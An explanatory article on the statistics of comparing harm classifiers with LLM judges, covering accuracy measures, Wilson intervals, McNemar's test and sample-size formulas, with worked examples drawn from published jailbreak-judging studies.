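# Comparing harm classifiers with LLM judges: how many labelled examples and training runs it takes

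## What harm classifiers and LLM judges do, and how labelled data scores them

Harm classifiers and LLM judges both decide automatically whether a text is harmful. A harm classifier is an existing language model that developers have fine-tuned, or trained further, on examples that people have marked as harmful or harmless. An LLM judge is a general large language model (LLM) of the kind that runs a chat assistant. It receives written instructions and a text, and returns a verdict without having been trained for the task. Companies use both to screen the text entering and leaving their AI products, and researchers use both to score safety tests.

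Harm classifiers and LLM judges do the same job, so a team often has to pick one. The obvious way is to run both on texts that people have already labelled and count the mistakes. The number of labelled texts needed depends on how far apart the two systems are in accuracy, how rare harm is and how reliable the labels are. It also depends on the slight variation in a classifier from one training run to the next, which the usual sample-size formulas in classical statistics leave out.

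### What goes in and what comes out

OpenAI offers developers a free moderation service built on a harm classifier. According to OpenAI's documentation, a developer submits text or an image and gets back a yes-or-no flag, plus a score between 0 and 1 for each of 13 categories such as harassment, self-harm and advice on illegal acts. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) lists de-identified real-world data, expert annotation and synthetic examples among the training data.

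A text is flagged when its score exceeds a threshold, which developers can set themselves. *OpenAI moderation guardrail*, a guide from Mozilla.ai, shows how to set the threshold to 0.1, which blocks borderline text that OpenAI's own flag lets through. A lower threshold catches more harmful text but also flags more harmless text. OpenAI plans to keep upgrading the underlying model and warns that policies based on the scores, including thresholds, may then need recalibration.

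Some classifiers give their verdict as a word. In *Llama Guard*, Inan, Upasani and colleagues at Meta (2023) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on three quarters of a set of 13,997 labelled prompts and responses. The model's output begins with "safe" or "unsafe". The probability the model assigns to that first word still provides a score, and a user can set any threshold on it.

An LLM judge relies on instructions where a classifier relies on training. In *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, Gao (2026) gave three small open models the same short instructions. Each model was shown a harmful request and an AI model's response, and had to answer with one word, Yes or No, whether the response complied by providing harmful content. Gao also computed a score from the probabilities of those two words, but a user who takes only the Yes or No has no threshold to adjust and has to rewrite the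 instructions to make the judge stricter.

Harm classifiers and LLM judges overlap. Llama Guard takes its list of harm categories as part of the input, and Inan and colleagues had some success giving it new categories without further training. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard goes further, since it is fine-tuned to apply whatever written policy the developer supplies. For the statistics, the source of variation matters more than whether a model is called a classifier or a judge. Results can vary between training runs when a team trains its own model, between wordings when it writes instructions, and in both ways with a hybrid.

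### Where teams use them, and what the choice turns on

One use is filtering live traffic. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) describes layers of protection around Astra, the company's frontier model: the model's own trained refusals, then system-level safety classifiers, then detection after the fact. The other use is scoring safety tests. Researchers who study jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to produce content it would normally refuse) report the share of attacks that succeed, and they usually use a machine to identify the successes because there can be thousands of responses. Companies also score safety tests of their own models this way. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports that the company used "LLM-based grading models" to score answers when it tested how safely gpt-oss-safeguard behaves as a chatbot.

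Speed matters a great deal when filtering live requests, but hardly at all when scoring a test overnight. If one filter checks the prompt and another checks the response, the user waits for both, as well as for the model and the network. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) quotes delays from 4 to 1,430 milliseconds per turn for different guard models. Much of that spread probably comes from differences in model size. In *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026), fine-tuned classifiers with 7 to 9 billion parameters took 50 to 90 milliseconds on one consumer graphics card. *GLiGuard* (2026) presents a classifier with 0.3 billion parameters that takes 26 milliseconds, up to 16.6 times less than the larger guard models it was compared with, and is nearly as accurate as the best of them. These are all fine-tuned systems. A general model is typically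 larger still, and if it writes out its reasoning before the verdict, each word adds delay and cost.

An LLM judge, however, is easier to update when the policy changes. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that a classifier is usually built by collecting thousands of examples and labelling them under a written policy. The model infers the policy from the labels and never receives the policy text as input. If the company later decides that jokes about cheating in a video game count as violations, it has to gather new labels and retrain the classifier, whereas it can update a judge by editing a paragraph of the policy.

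Judges have that flexibility, but they may be less accurate than classifiers. OpenAI reports that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality labels can still beat gpt-oss-safeguard when it works from the policy alone. OpenAI gives no figures, but the claim is believable because it concedes a weakness in the company's own product. The company also says that running such a model over all of a platform's content is difficult because of the computing it needs. Its internal version has used up to 16% of total computing in some launches. For biology and self-harm, OpenAI therefore uses small, fast classifiers to pick out anything that might be relevant, and the slower model then examines what they pick. A team that copies this arrangement still needs to know how accurate each part is.

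### Counting right and wrong verdicts

The team measures accuracy by comparing each verdict from a classifier or judge with a reference label, which is the human verdict on the same example. Gao, for instance, used the majority vote of three annotators. In *Sample size calculation for data reliability and diagnostic performance*, a guide for radiologists, Monti, Ambrogi and Sardanelli (2024) prefer the word "reference" to the more common "gold standard" because no such standard is perfect, which is also true of human verdicts on harm.

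In this invented example, people have labelled 200 texts, 50 as harmful and 150 as harmless, and a harm classifier gives the following verdicts.

| | Reference label: harmful | Reference label: harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| System flags the text | 45 | 9 | 54 |
| System does not flag it | 5 | 141 | 146 |
| Total | 50 | 150 | 200 |

Every common measure is a ratio of cells in this table.

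- Recall is the share of harmful examples that the system flags: 45/50, or 90%. Medical papers call it sensitivity.
- The false-positive rate is the share of harmless examples that it flags: 9/150, or 6%. Medical papers usually give the complement, specificity, here 94%.
- Precision is the share of flagged examples that are harmful: 45/54, or 83%.
- Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that match the reference label: (45 + 141)/200, or 93%.
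- F1 combines precision and recall in their harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which comes to 87% here. The 141 harmless texts that the system rightly left alone play no part in it.

Accuracy is the easiest of these to misread. A system that never flags anything would get 150 of the 200 texts right, giving it an accuracy of 75% and a recall of zero. Monti and colleagues point out more generally that two tests can have the same accuracy while one misses most cases and the other raises many false alarms.

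One of Gao's judges, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, shows how this looks in practice. On 596 labelled responses it had a precision of 94%, which sounds excellent, and an accuracy of 62%, which sounds mediocre. Its recall was 17%. Working back from Gao's percentages, people had marked about 270 of the responses as harmful, and the judge caught 47 of them. A judge that answered No every time would have had an accuracy of 55%. (Gao did not tune the instructions, so some of this may be the fault of the wording.)

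Another weakness of precision is that it changes with the share of harmful texts in the test set, even when the system stays the same. This becomes a serious problem when harm is rare. Recall and the false-positive rate do not depend on that share, so they are better for estimating how the system will perform on real traffic, provided that the harmful texts in the test set resemble those in real traffic.

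### How far off a measured recall can be

The classifier in the table flagged 45 of 50 harmful texts. With another 50 texts from the same source it might have flagged 43 or 48. The standard error measures how much a result typically moves from one such draw to the next. For a proportion p measured on n examples it is

√( p(1 − p) / n )

For recall, n counts only the harmful examples, so it is 50 here, not 200. The standard error is therefore √(0.9 × 0.1 / 50), or 4.2 percentage points. The simple 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the measured 90% recall, from 81.7% to 98.3%. If the team drew many test sets and computed an interval from each in this way, about 95% of the intervals should contain the true recall.

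The simple formula's 95% interval often contains the true value less than 95% of the time, and it does worst for proportions near 0 and 1, where good classifiers score. If the system flags all 50 harmful texts, then p is 1, the standard error is zero, and the interval shrinks to the single value 100%, even though 50 examples can't prove a classifier perfect. For less extreme proportions, Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, calculated how often the nominal 95% interval contains the true value. With 100 examples, it does so 95.2% of the time when the true proportion is 10.6%, but only 91.1% of the time when it is 10.7%. The formula is symmetric between a proportion and its complement, so the same drop occurs between a true recall of 89.4% and one of 89.3%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests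 of language models whose true accuracy could lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and found that with 100 questions the simple 95% interval contained the true value 92.5% of the time.

The Wilson interval repairs most of this. It collects every true value that is compatible with the observed count, and for each candidate it uses the standard error that would hold if the candidate were correct, in place of one computed from the observed proportion. With x successes out of n and z = 1.96, the result is

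(x + z²/2) / (n + z²) ± z√n / (n + z²) × √( p(1 − p) + z²/(4n) )

The Wilson interval's centre is shifted slightly from the observed rate towards 50%, and its width is never zero. For 50 out of 50, it runs from 92.9% to 100%, which is a sensible range for 50 examples.

The "exact", or Clopper–Pearson, interval uses the binomial distribution directly and contains the true value at least 95% of the time. That guarantee makes the interval wider. For 45 out of 50, it runs from 78.2% to 96.7%, compared with 78.6% to 95.7% for Wilson. Brown and colleagues call it "wastefully conservative", and Bowyer and colleagues also recommend Wilson, or a Bayesian interval that behaves much the same. Both the exact and Wilson intervals are much better than the simple formula, and a team that must not overstate its certainty has a reason to use the exact one.

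Here is what a measured recall of 90% is worth at three sizes of test set.

| Harmful examples | Flagged | Simple interval | Wilson interval | Width of Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 45 | 81.7% to 98.3% | 78.6% to 95.7% | 17.0 points |
| 200 | 180 | 85.8% to 94.2% | 85.1% to 93.4% | 8.4 points |
| 1,000 | 900 | 88.1% to 91.9% | 88.0% to 91.7% | 3.7 points |

With 50 harmful examples, a team can't tell whether the classifier misses one harmful text in five or one in twenty. Halving the margin of error takes about four times as many examples. Monti and colleagues give the planning formula n = z²p(1 − p)/E², where E is the margin of error on either side. To measure a recall near 90% to within 3 points, a team needs 385 harmful examples.

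Published work often skips this step. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, cites a survey of more than 400 benchmark papers in which only 16% reported any statistics. Arawjo also prefers 95% intervals to bare standard errors, which can make readers overconfident. Readers may take a range of one standard error to either side for the full uncertainty, but it covers the true value only about two times in three.

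### What it means to detect a difference

To compare two systems' recall, the team wants an interval around the difference between the two values. Checking whether each system's own interval overlaps the other's is a common shortcut, but it is the wrong test. In the standard large-sample method, as Bowyer and colleagues explain, a difference is statistically significant at the 5% level exactly when its 95% interval excludes zero.

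That 5% is the significance level, the risk of a false alarm that the team accepts in advance. If the two systems were equally accurate, about one study in twenty would still find a statistically significant difference. Power is the probability that a study detects a difference of a stated size if that difference exists. The usual target is 80%, which means that one study in five misses a real difference of that size.

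A study's power depends on the size of the difference to be detected. The same study may be almost certain to detect a gap of 20 points and very unlikely to detect a gap of 2. The minimum detectable difference is the smallest true difference that a study of a given size detects with the chosen power, here 80%. If it is 8 points, and the classifier is really 4 points better than the judge, the likely result is "no significant difference", which could be misread as evidence that the two are equally good. Monti and colleagues advise choosing the study size, power and minimum detectable difference before collecting any data, because a study that is too small may reach no conclusion and one that is too large wastes labellers' time. For two systems, the calculation also depends on how often they give different verdicts on the same text.

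All of these formulas account only for chance in which examples landed in the test set, but chance affects the results in three other ways. Retraining a classifier on the same data with a different random seed produces a model that gives different verdicts on some texts, so testing one trained copy measures only one of many possible models. A judge's verdict can change with the wording of its instructions or from one run to the next. The reference labels also depend on who assigned them, since other people would sometimes have chosen differently. Labelling another thousand texts narrows the interval in the table above, but it does not show whether the tested classifier came from an unusually good training run.

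## What published comparisons have found, and on how many labels

Published comparisons of harm classifiers and LLM judges use from 100 to more than 37,000 labelled texts. In some, the gap is so wide that several hundred labels are enough to show which performs better, but in others the winner leads by only a handful of texts and a new sample could easily reverse the ranking. Where authors report no confidence intervals, readers can usually calculate them from the published percentages.

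### A wide gap on 596 responses

Gao's comparison gives the clearest result in favour of a classifier. It uses HarmBench, a public benchmark of harmful requests for testing jailbreaks. The benchmark's developers fine-tuned a 13-billion-parameter classifier to score responses to these requests, and released 596 labelled request-response pairs for validating it. Gao ran the classifier and the three small judges on all 596 pairs.

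Gao's percentages work out to 270 harmful responses and 326 harmless ones. *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (Davis, Emil-Popescu and Jana, 2026) uses the same set, and its counts add up to the same totals. The rest of the table can be calculated from those two numbers.

| System | Harmful flagged (of 270) | Recall, with 95% Wilson interval | Harmless flagged (of 326) | False-positive rate | Accuracy |
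|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 263 | 97.4% (94.7% to 98.7%) | 52 | 16% | 90% |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | 175 | 64.8% (58.9% to 70.3%) | 41 | 13% | 77% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 47 | 17.4% (13.4% to 22.4%) | 3 | 1% | 62% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 16 | 5.9% (3.7% to 9.4%) | 2 | 1% | 57% |

The recall intervals are narrow compared with the gaps between them, so 270 harmful responses are more than enough to rank the classifier first and Phi-3.5-mini second on recall.

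The accuracy gap takes a little more work. The classifier gave 59 wrong verdicts and Phi-3.5-mini gave 136, so the classifier leads by 77 responses, or 12.9 points. How certain that lead is depends on the number of disagreements, meaning responses on which the two systems gave different verdicts. Gao doesn't report that number, but it has an upper limit. If the two systems never erred on the same response, there were 59 + 136 = 195 disagreements, and any overlap in their errors would reduce the total. For d disagreements and a lead of g among n examples, the standard error of the difference in accuracy is

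√( d − g²/n ) / n

With d = 195, g = 77 and n = 596, the standard error is 2.3 points. The lead is a little over 5.6 standard errors from zero, and its 95% interval runs from 8.4 to 17.4 points. This is the least favourable case, so the classifier's win over Phi-3.5-mini holds whatever the missing number is.

The same calculation can't show which of the two raises more false alarms. The classifier flagged 52 harmless responses and Phi-3.5-mini flagged 41. If the classifier also flagged all 41 of Phi-3.5-mini's, the two would disagree on 11 harmless responses, all of them the classifier's errors, and chance alone would produce a split that uneven about once in a thousand tries. If they flagged no harmless response in common, they would disagree on 93, split 52 to 41, which chance could easily produce. Gao writes that the classifier over-flags while the judges keep high precision and miss harm.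 That describes the two Qwen models well, but Phi-3.5-mini's precision was 81%, slightly below the classifier's 83.5%.

Gao recommends that researchers prefer a dedicated classifier for scoring attacks. The evidence is strong for these four systems but much weaker for classifiers and judges in general. The judges have at most about 7 billion parameters, and Gao left frontier models for future work. Gao also did not tune the judges' instructions. The models were compressed to 4 bits per weight to fit everything on one free graphics card. The compressed classifier reproduced the benchmark's stored verdicts on 98.7% of the responses, but Gao doesn't report this check for the judges.

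The test set also favours the classifier. HarmBench's developers built it to validate this model, so the labels probably follow the definition of harm that the model learned in training, while a prompted judge has only a few lines of instructions to work from. Davis and colleagues left fine-tuned classifiers out of their own comparison because, they write, such classifiers were trained on the same human-labelled responses. If the training data included these 596 responses, part of the classifier's 97% recall comes from memorisation. It may not have included them, since developers normally keep a validation set out of training, and neither paper makes this clear.

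### Other judges on the same responses

Gao's judges might have done badly because of the wording or because the models were old. Davis and colleagues used different wording and newer models, and also found low recall that varied widely from model to model. They asked three models of 8 to 12 billion parameters whether the response complied with the request, yes or no. On the HarmBench responses, Qwen 3.5 9B caught 1% of the harmful ones, Ministral 3 8B caught 3% and Gemma 4 12B caught 59%. A simple rule that flags any response that doesn't open with a stock refusal phrase got 72% of the verdicts right, about the same as Gemma, the most accurate of the three models, at 71%.

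Small models do better with a more elaborate procedure, which Davis and colleagues call the semantic reconstruction game. A model first sees only the response and writes the request that the response would answer. A second call generates five decoys, which resemble the original request but ask for something different. The model then compares the reconstruction with each decoy in turn and picks the one that asks for the same thing as the original request, or neither. The response counts as harmful if the model picks the reconstruction in at least three of the five comparisons.

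This procedure raised Gemma's recall on the HarmBench responses to 71% and its accuracy to 83%. The classifier in Gao's test still classified 42 more responses correctly, a lead of 7 points. That lead is more than three standard errors, even if the two never erred on the same response. On this test set at least, a better procedure narrows the gap between small judges and the classifier but does not close it.

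Davis and colleagues also ran both procedures on 1,361 labelled responses from StrongREJECT, another jailbreak benchmark. Harmful responses make up 21% of this set, compared with 45% of the HarmBench set. With Qwen 3.5 9B, the game raised recall by 62 points on each set, from 3% to 66% on StrongREJECT and from 1% to 64% on HarmBench. The false-positive rate rose by a similar amount on both, to about 10%, but accuracy rose by 5 points on StrongREJECT and 24 points on HarmBench.

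Almost all of that difference comes from the share of harmful responses, so the recall and false-positive rates behind a published accuracy gap are a better basis for planning a study than the gap itself. Both gains in accuracy are well beyond what chance would explain. Davis and colleagues are among the few who publish intervals. Their interval for the game's mean error on HarmBench, averaged over the three models, is 0.205 to 0.244, compared with 0.359 to 0.418 for the plain judge.

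### Choosing a judge on a lead of two responses

Before comparing a judge with a classifier, a team has to choose the judge, and published choices often rest on small leads over other models. In *DoubtProbe*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) needed a judge to measure how often their defence against jailbreaks made a chatbot refuse harmless requests. Three experts labelled 400 responses as refusals or answers, and the researchers compared seven general models with the majority label. (These labels record refusals, not harm, but the statistics are the same.) They chose Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which agreed with 89.6% of the labels, compared with 89.2% for GPT-4o, 88.8% for Gemini 2.5 and 88.2% for DeepSeek-R1.

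Claude's lead over GPT-4o is one or two responses in 400, and its lead over DeepSeek-R1 is five or six. If two judges are equally good, each disagreement is as likely to favour one as the other, so five disagreements all favour the same judge 6% of the time, and six do so 3% of the time. A lead of fewer than six therefore can't be statistically significant at the 5% level, however large the test set. A lead of exactly six is significant only if the two judges agree on all the other responses, which is very unlikely when each is wrong more than 40 times.

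The 95% interval around Claude's score runs from about 86% to 92%, which includes the scores of all four leading models. The experts agreed with one another on 90.4% of the responses, which left little room for any judge to score clearly above the others. (A share of 400 responses must be a multiple of 0.25%, so 89.6% can't be a share of all 400, and some responses may have been left out of the count.) Claude was not a bad choice, but GPT-4o would have been as good, and price or speed could reasonably have decided between them.

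For judging harm itself, Yin and colleagues chose GPT-4o, which agreed with the human majority on 98.3% of a second sample, ahead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 97.5%. They drew 50 responses from each type of attack, which would make 600 in all if the sample covered the twelve types in their list of test data. GPT-4o's lead would then be about five responses, fewer than the minimum of six needed, so this ranking of the top two isn't secure either. DeepSeek-V3, the last of the seven at 93.2%, would trail GPT-4o by about 30 responses, enough to rule it out.

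On a smaller test set, a method needs a bigger lead for the difference to be significant. JailbreakBench, a 2024 benchmark with 100 harmful behaviours, uses Llama-3-70B, a general model, to judge attacks, which is the opposite of what Gao recommends. Robey (2024), one of its developers, describes an earlier comparison in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*. It tested six automatic scoring methods on 100 prompts and responses, using the majority vote of three experts as the reference. With 100 responses, a lead can be significant only if it is at least six responses, or 6 points. A method that agrees with the experts on 90 of the 100 has an interval from 83% to 94%.

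*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that GPT-4o-mini agreed with people on 93% of 200 responses, the highest rate among four judges. The confidence interval is 89% to 96%, and a lead of less than 3 points over the second judge could not be significant. In 13 of its 14 disagreements with people, GPT-4o-mini passed a response that they called unsafe, and in the other it flagged one that they called safe. Chance would rarely produce such an uneven split, so 200 labels can be enough to show that a judge leans towards missing harm, even when they are too few to show whether it is the best judge available.

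### Current frontier judges and fine-tuned classifiers

The judges that Gao and Davis tested are far weaker than the frontier models a company would probably use in 2026. Liao, Li and colleagues (2026) provide a more current comparison in *CompanionSafe*, which covers harms specific to AI companions (chatbots that play a friend or partner), such as manipulation and control. They fine-tuned Llama Guard 3, an 8-billion-parameter classifier, on 16,846 examples of conversations with AI companions and named the result CompanionGuard. They tested it on 857 further examples, 528 of them unsafe, against three recent general models that had only written instructions.

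Liao and colleagues report accuracy and F1. Together with the number of unsafe examples, those two figures determine recall and the false-positive rate.

| System | Accuracy | F1 | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CompanionGuard | 73.5% | 77.5% | 74% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.0% | 78.3% | 82% | 44% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 68.4% | 78.6% | 94% | 73% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 68.4% | 73.5% | 71% | 36% |

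CompanionGuard has the highest accuracy, 1.5 points (about 13 of the 857 examples) above Claude Sonnet 5. That lead would be statistically significant only if the two systems disagreed on at most about 43 examples. Each is wrong on more than 220, so they would have to make nearly all the same mistakes, and the next two columns show that they don't. Claude and GPT-5.6 Luna both have a higher F1 than CompanionGuard. These results therefore don't settle whether CompanionGuard or Claude is better overall.

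Their recall and false-positive rates do differ. Claude catches about 44 more of the unsafe examples and wrongly flags about 57 more of the safe ones. Both differences are close to three standard errors or more, even if the two systems never err on the same example. Claude is stricter under these instructions. Lowering CompanionGuard's threshold might give it similar rates, so a comparison at one setting doesn't show which system separates safe from unsafe text better. The pattern is also the reverse of Gao's, where the judges missed harm. Here, GPT-5.6 Luna flags almost three quarters of the harmless examples.

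The source of the labels is a bigger worry than their number. Claude Sonnet 5 supplied them by judging whole dialogues, and it was also one of the systems under test, which gives it an advantage. CompanionGuard has a similar advantage because it trained on labels from the same source. In a separate check, Claude's verdicts on dialogues agreed with human ones at a kappa of 0.95, where kappa measures agreement beyond chance and 1 is perfect. That is reassuring, though Liao and colleagues warn that biases specific to this judge may affect the results. Many of the examples also come in pairs from the same dialogue, one ending just before the first harmful reply and the other just after it, so the 857 examples probably carry less information than 857 separate conversations would.

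If Liao and colleagues had tested only ready-made classifiers, they would have reached the opposite conclusion. Without the extra training, Llama Guard 3 scored 47% when given the same list of harm categories, and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, the hybrid that reads a written policy, scored 60%. Both scored below the 62% that a system would get by flagging everything. All three general models beat both by margins that 857 labels are easily enough to establish. At least for an unusual kind of harm, whether a classifier beats a judge seems to depend mostly on whether the team has training data for that harm.

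Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) tested 13 systems in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, the closest thing to a direct comparison on human labels. The systems included general judges such as GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, and models fine-tuned for safety such as Llama Guard 4 and gpt-oss-safeguard. The three test sets hold 194 English prompts that mention recent slang or events, 779 prompts in four other languages, and 1,000 responses from a public benchmark.

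The smallest set, with 194 prompts, is too small to reliably rank systems with similar accuracy. If two systems are both about 80% accurate and share half of their errors, they disagree on about 39 prompts, and one has to lead by more than 6 points for the difference to be significant. On the set of 1,000, the same assumptions lower that threshold to just under 3 points. Alloula and colleagues ran every system five times and drew error bars from the spread of the runs. Those bars show how much a judge's verdicts vary across runs on the same 194 prompts, but not how much the scores would change with 194 different prompts, so they understate the uncertainty in the ranking.

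Alloula and colleagues, whose aim was not a ranking, found that a short explanation of the unfamiliar term raised the average F1 on the 194 prompts by 0.06. But when they changed the safety policy in the instructions, the judges mostly applied the same standard of what is unsafe as before. This weakens one of the main arguments for judges, that a team can change the policy quickly by editing a paragraph. The edit may not change the verdicts, so the team has to test it on labelled examples too.

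More labels don't always make a ranking more reliable. In *Who Judges the Judges?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) scored seven automatic judges on 37,660 Chinese question-and-answer records and found that no judge had both the best recall and the lowest false-positive rate on the adversarial questions. The records aren't independent, because four models answered the same 9,415 questions, most of which are disguised versions of 538 originals. If they were independent, the standard error of an accuracy near 90% would be about 0.15 percentage points. Other models supplied the labels through a procedure based on their agreement, and three experts audited only some of them. If the labelling models misjudge some kind of answer, they will do so throughout the dataset, and the standard error won't reflect this. Yang and colleagues cite *A Coin Flip for Safety*, an audit that used 6,642 human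 labels.

The table compares these studies. Its last column shows only whether each study had enough labels, so a study marked "yes" may still have used a test set that favours one side.

| Study | Reference labels | Result | Enough labels for the ranking? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao | 596, from people | Classifier 12.9 points more accurate than the best of three small judges | Yes, even if their errors never coincide |
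| Davis and colleagues | 596 and 1,361, from people | With Qwen 3.5 9B, the game is 24 and 5 points more accurate than a plain judge | Yes, on both sets |
| Yin and colleagues | 400, from people, on refusals | Top four of seven judges within 1.4 points | No |
| Robey | 100, from people | Six scoring methods compared | Not for any lead under 6 points |
| *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* | 200, from people | Best of four judges agrees with 93% of labels | Not for any lead under 3 points |
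| Liao and colleagues | 857, from Claude Sonnet 5 | Fine-tuned classifier 1.5 points more accurate than Claude Sonnet 5 | No for accuracy; yes for recall and false-positive rate |
| Alloula and colleagues | 194, 779 and 1,000, from people | 13 systems compared; added context raises average F1 by 0.06 on the smallest set | Only for leads above roughly 6 points on the smallest set and 3 on the largest |
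| Yang and colleagues | 37,660, from models, with a partial expert audit | No judge best on every measure | Yes, but errors in the labels could still change the order |

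## Comparing two systems on the same examples

Published comparisons usually leave out the number of disagreements, so readers can only put limits on how certain a lead is. A team that runs its own comparison can count them by giving the classifier and the judge the same labelled examples and recording whether each system matches the reference label. Examples that both systems get right, or both get wrong, can't show which is more accurate. The number of labelled examples the team needs therefore depends on how often the two systems disagree and how unevenly the disagreements split.

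### One test set or two

Suppose a team has a harm classifier and an LLM judge that behave as follows. The percentages are hypothetical.

| | Harmful examples | Harmless examples |
|---|---|---|
| Both flag the text | 82% | 0.2% |
| Only the classifier flags it | 8% | 0.8% |
| Only the judge flags it | 3% | 0.3% |
| Neither flags it | 7% | 98.7% |
| Classifier's total | 90% (recall) | 1.0% (false-positive rate) |
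| Judge's total | 85% (recall) | 0.5% (false-positive rate) |

The classifier catches more harm, and it also raises twice as many false alarms.

If the team tested the classifier on one set of harmful texts and the judge on another, each recall would depend on the luck of its own sample, and the two errors would add up. On a shared set, an unusually hard batch of texts lowers both scores, and much of the luck cancels when the team subtracts one from the other. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error of the difference in each case:

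separate sets: √( SE_A² + SE_B² )

shared set: √( SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r × SE_A × SE_B )

SE_A and SE_B are the standard errors of the two scores, and r is the correlation between the two systems' results on the same examples. Miller expects r to be positive even for unrelated models and calls the gain from pairing "free".

With the assumed percentages, r is 0.51. On 343 harmful texts, the recall gap of 5 points has a standard error of 1.8 points, so its 95% interval runs from 1.5 to 8.5 points. On the same data, the formula for separate sets would give a standard error of 2.5 points and an interval from 0.1 to 9.9 points.

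### McNemar's test

The standard test for paired verdicts needs only two counts: b, the number of examples that only the classifier gets right, and c, the number that only the judge gets right. On n examples, the difference in accuracy is (b − c)/n. If all the examples are harmful, getting one right means flagging it, so this is also the difference in recall.

If the two systems are equally accurate, each disagreement is as likely to favour one as the other. The count b then behaves like the number of heads in b + c tosses of a fair coin, which has an average of (b + c)/2 and a standard deviation of √(b + c)/2. The distance of b from its average, in standard deviations, is

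z = ( b − (b + c)/2 ) / ( √(b + c)/2 ) = (b − c) / √(b + c)

A value of z above 1.96 or below −1.96 is significant at the 5% level. This is McNemar's test, from *Note on the sampling error of the difference between correlated proportions* (McNemar, 1947). Many programs report the square of z and compare it with a chi-square distribution, which gives the same answer.

On 343 harmful examples, the assumed rates would produce about 27 disagreements in the classifier's favour and 10 in the judge's. Then z is 17/√37, or 2.8, and the p-value (the probability of a split at least this uneven if the systems were equally accurate) is 0.005. The calculation uses only the disagreements, so z would still be 2.8 if the same 27 and 10 came from 3,430 examples, but the gap between the systems would be half a percentage point instead of five.

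When disagreements are few, the normal curve behind the 1.96 is only a rough match for coin tosses. The exact version of the test adds up the coin-toss probabilities directly. If c is the smaller count, it is

exact p = 2 × [ C(b+c, 0) + C(b+c, 1) + … + C(b+c, c) ] / 2^(b+c)

where C(b+c, k) is the number of ways to get k heads in b + c tosses. The mid-p version counts only half the probability of the observed split in each tail, which amounts to

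mid-p = exact p − C(b+c, c) / 2^(b+c)

With 100 harmful examples, the assumed rates give a typical split of 8 to 3. The p-value is 0.13 from the normal curve, 0.23 from the exact test and 0.15 from mid-p. None is close to significant, so a team with this many harmful examples would probably miss a real 5-point gap.

The choice of version can decide whether a close result counts as significant. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, describe a study of 161 cancer patients in which 16 changed in one direction and 6 in the other. The p-value is 0.033 with the normal version, 0.035 with mid-p and 0.053 with the exact test. They also calculated how often each version gives a false alarm in 9,595 scenarios with 10 to 100 pairs. The exact test's false alarm rate averaged 2%, well below the 5% allowed, so it misses more real differences than it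 needs to. The normal version went over 5% in 29% of the scenarios, but never above 5.4%. Mid-p never went over 5%, and it was almost as powerful as the normal version.

Fagerland and colleagues recommend mid-p, and there is little reason to use anything else on small counts. Mid-p also lowers the smallest number of disagreements that can give a significant result from six to five. When all five favour the same system, the p-value is 0.03.

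### Connor's formula

Before collecting labels, a team can use the same reasoning to work out how many it needs. Let ψ (psi) be the disagreement rate and δ (delta) the true difference in accuracy between the systems. If the systems were equally accurate, the measured difference would have a standard error of √(ψ/n). To be significant, the measured difference therefore has to exceed z(α/2) × √(ψ/n), where α is the significance level and z(α/2) is 1.96 for a level of 5%.

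When the true difference is δ, the standard error is slightly smaller, √((ψ − δ²)/n). For 80% power, δ has to lie 0.84 of these standard errors above the threshold for significance. Statisticians write that 0.84 as z(β), where β is the accepted risk of missing the difference. Putting the two distances together gives

δ = z(α/2) × √(ψ/n) + z(β) × √((ψ − δ²)/n)

and solving for n gives the formula that Connor published in 1987:

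n = ( z(α/2) × √ψ + z(β) × √(ψ − δ²) )² / δ²

Zarathu's *Calculate Sample Size Needed to Compare Paired Proportions* is an online calculator that applies this formula. Lachin's *Power and sample size evaluation for the McNemar test* (1992) compares several alternatives, which differ mainly in the variance they assume when there is a real difference. According to the documentation of the statistics package SAS, Connor's version slightly overstates the number of examples needed and the main alternative slightly understates it. When planning a comparison, it is safer to overstate the number than to understate it.

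In the running example, the systems disagree on 8% + 3% = 11% of harmful examples, and the difference in recall is 5 points. With ψ = 0.11 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives 343 harmful examples. For separate test sets, the usual formula is

n per system = ( z(α/2) + z(β) )² × ( p_A(1 − p_A) + p_B(1 − p_B) ) / δ²

where p_A and p_B are the two recalls. It gives 683 harmful examples for each system, or 1,366 in all, so sharing one set saves three quarters of the labels.

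On harmless examples, the disagreement rate is 1.1% and the difference in false-positive rate is half a point, and the requirement rises to about 3,450. Yet both studies would produce about 38 disagreements. In both cases 8 disagreements in 11 go the same way, and a study needs roughly the same number of disagreements to detect the same uneven split. Harmless examples produce disagreements at a tenth of the rate, so the team needs ten times as many of them. (The number of texts it has to collect to find 343 harmful ones depends on the base rate.)

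The next table gives the number of examples for other combinations, at 5% significance and 80% power.

| True difference | 6% disagreement | 11% disagreement | 22% disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 186 | 343 | 689 |
| 3 points | 521 | 957 | 1,917 |
| 2 points | 1,175 | 2,157 | 4,315 |

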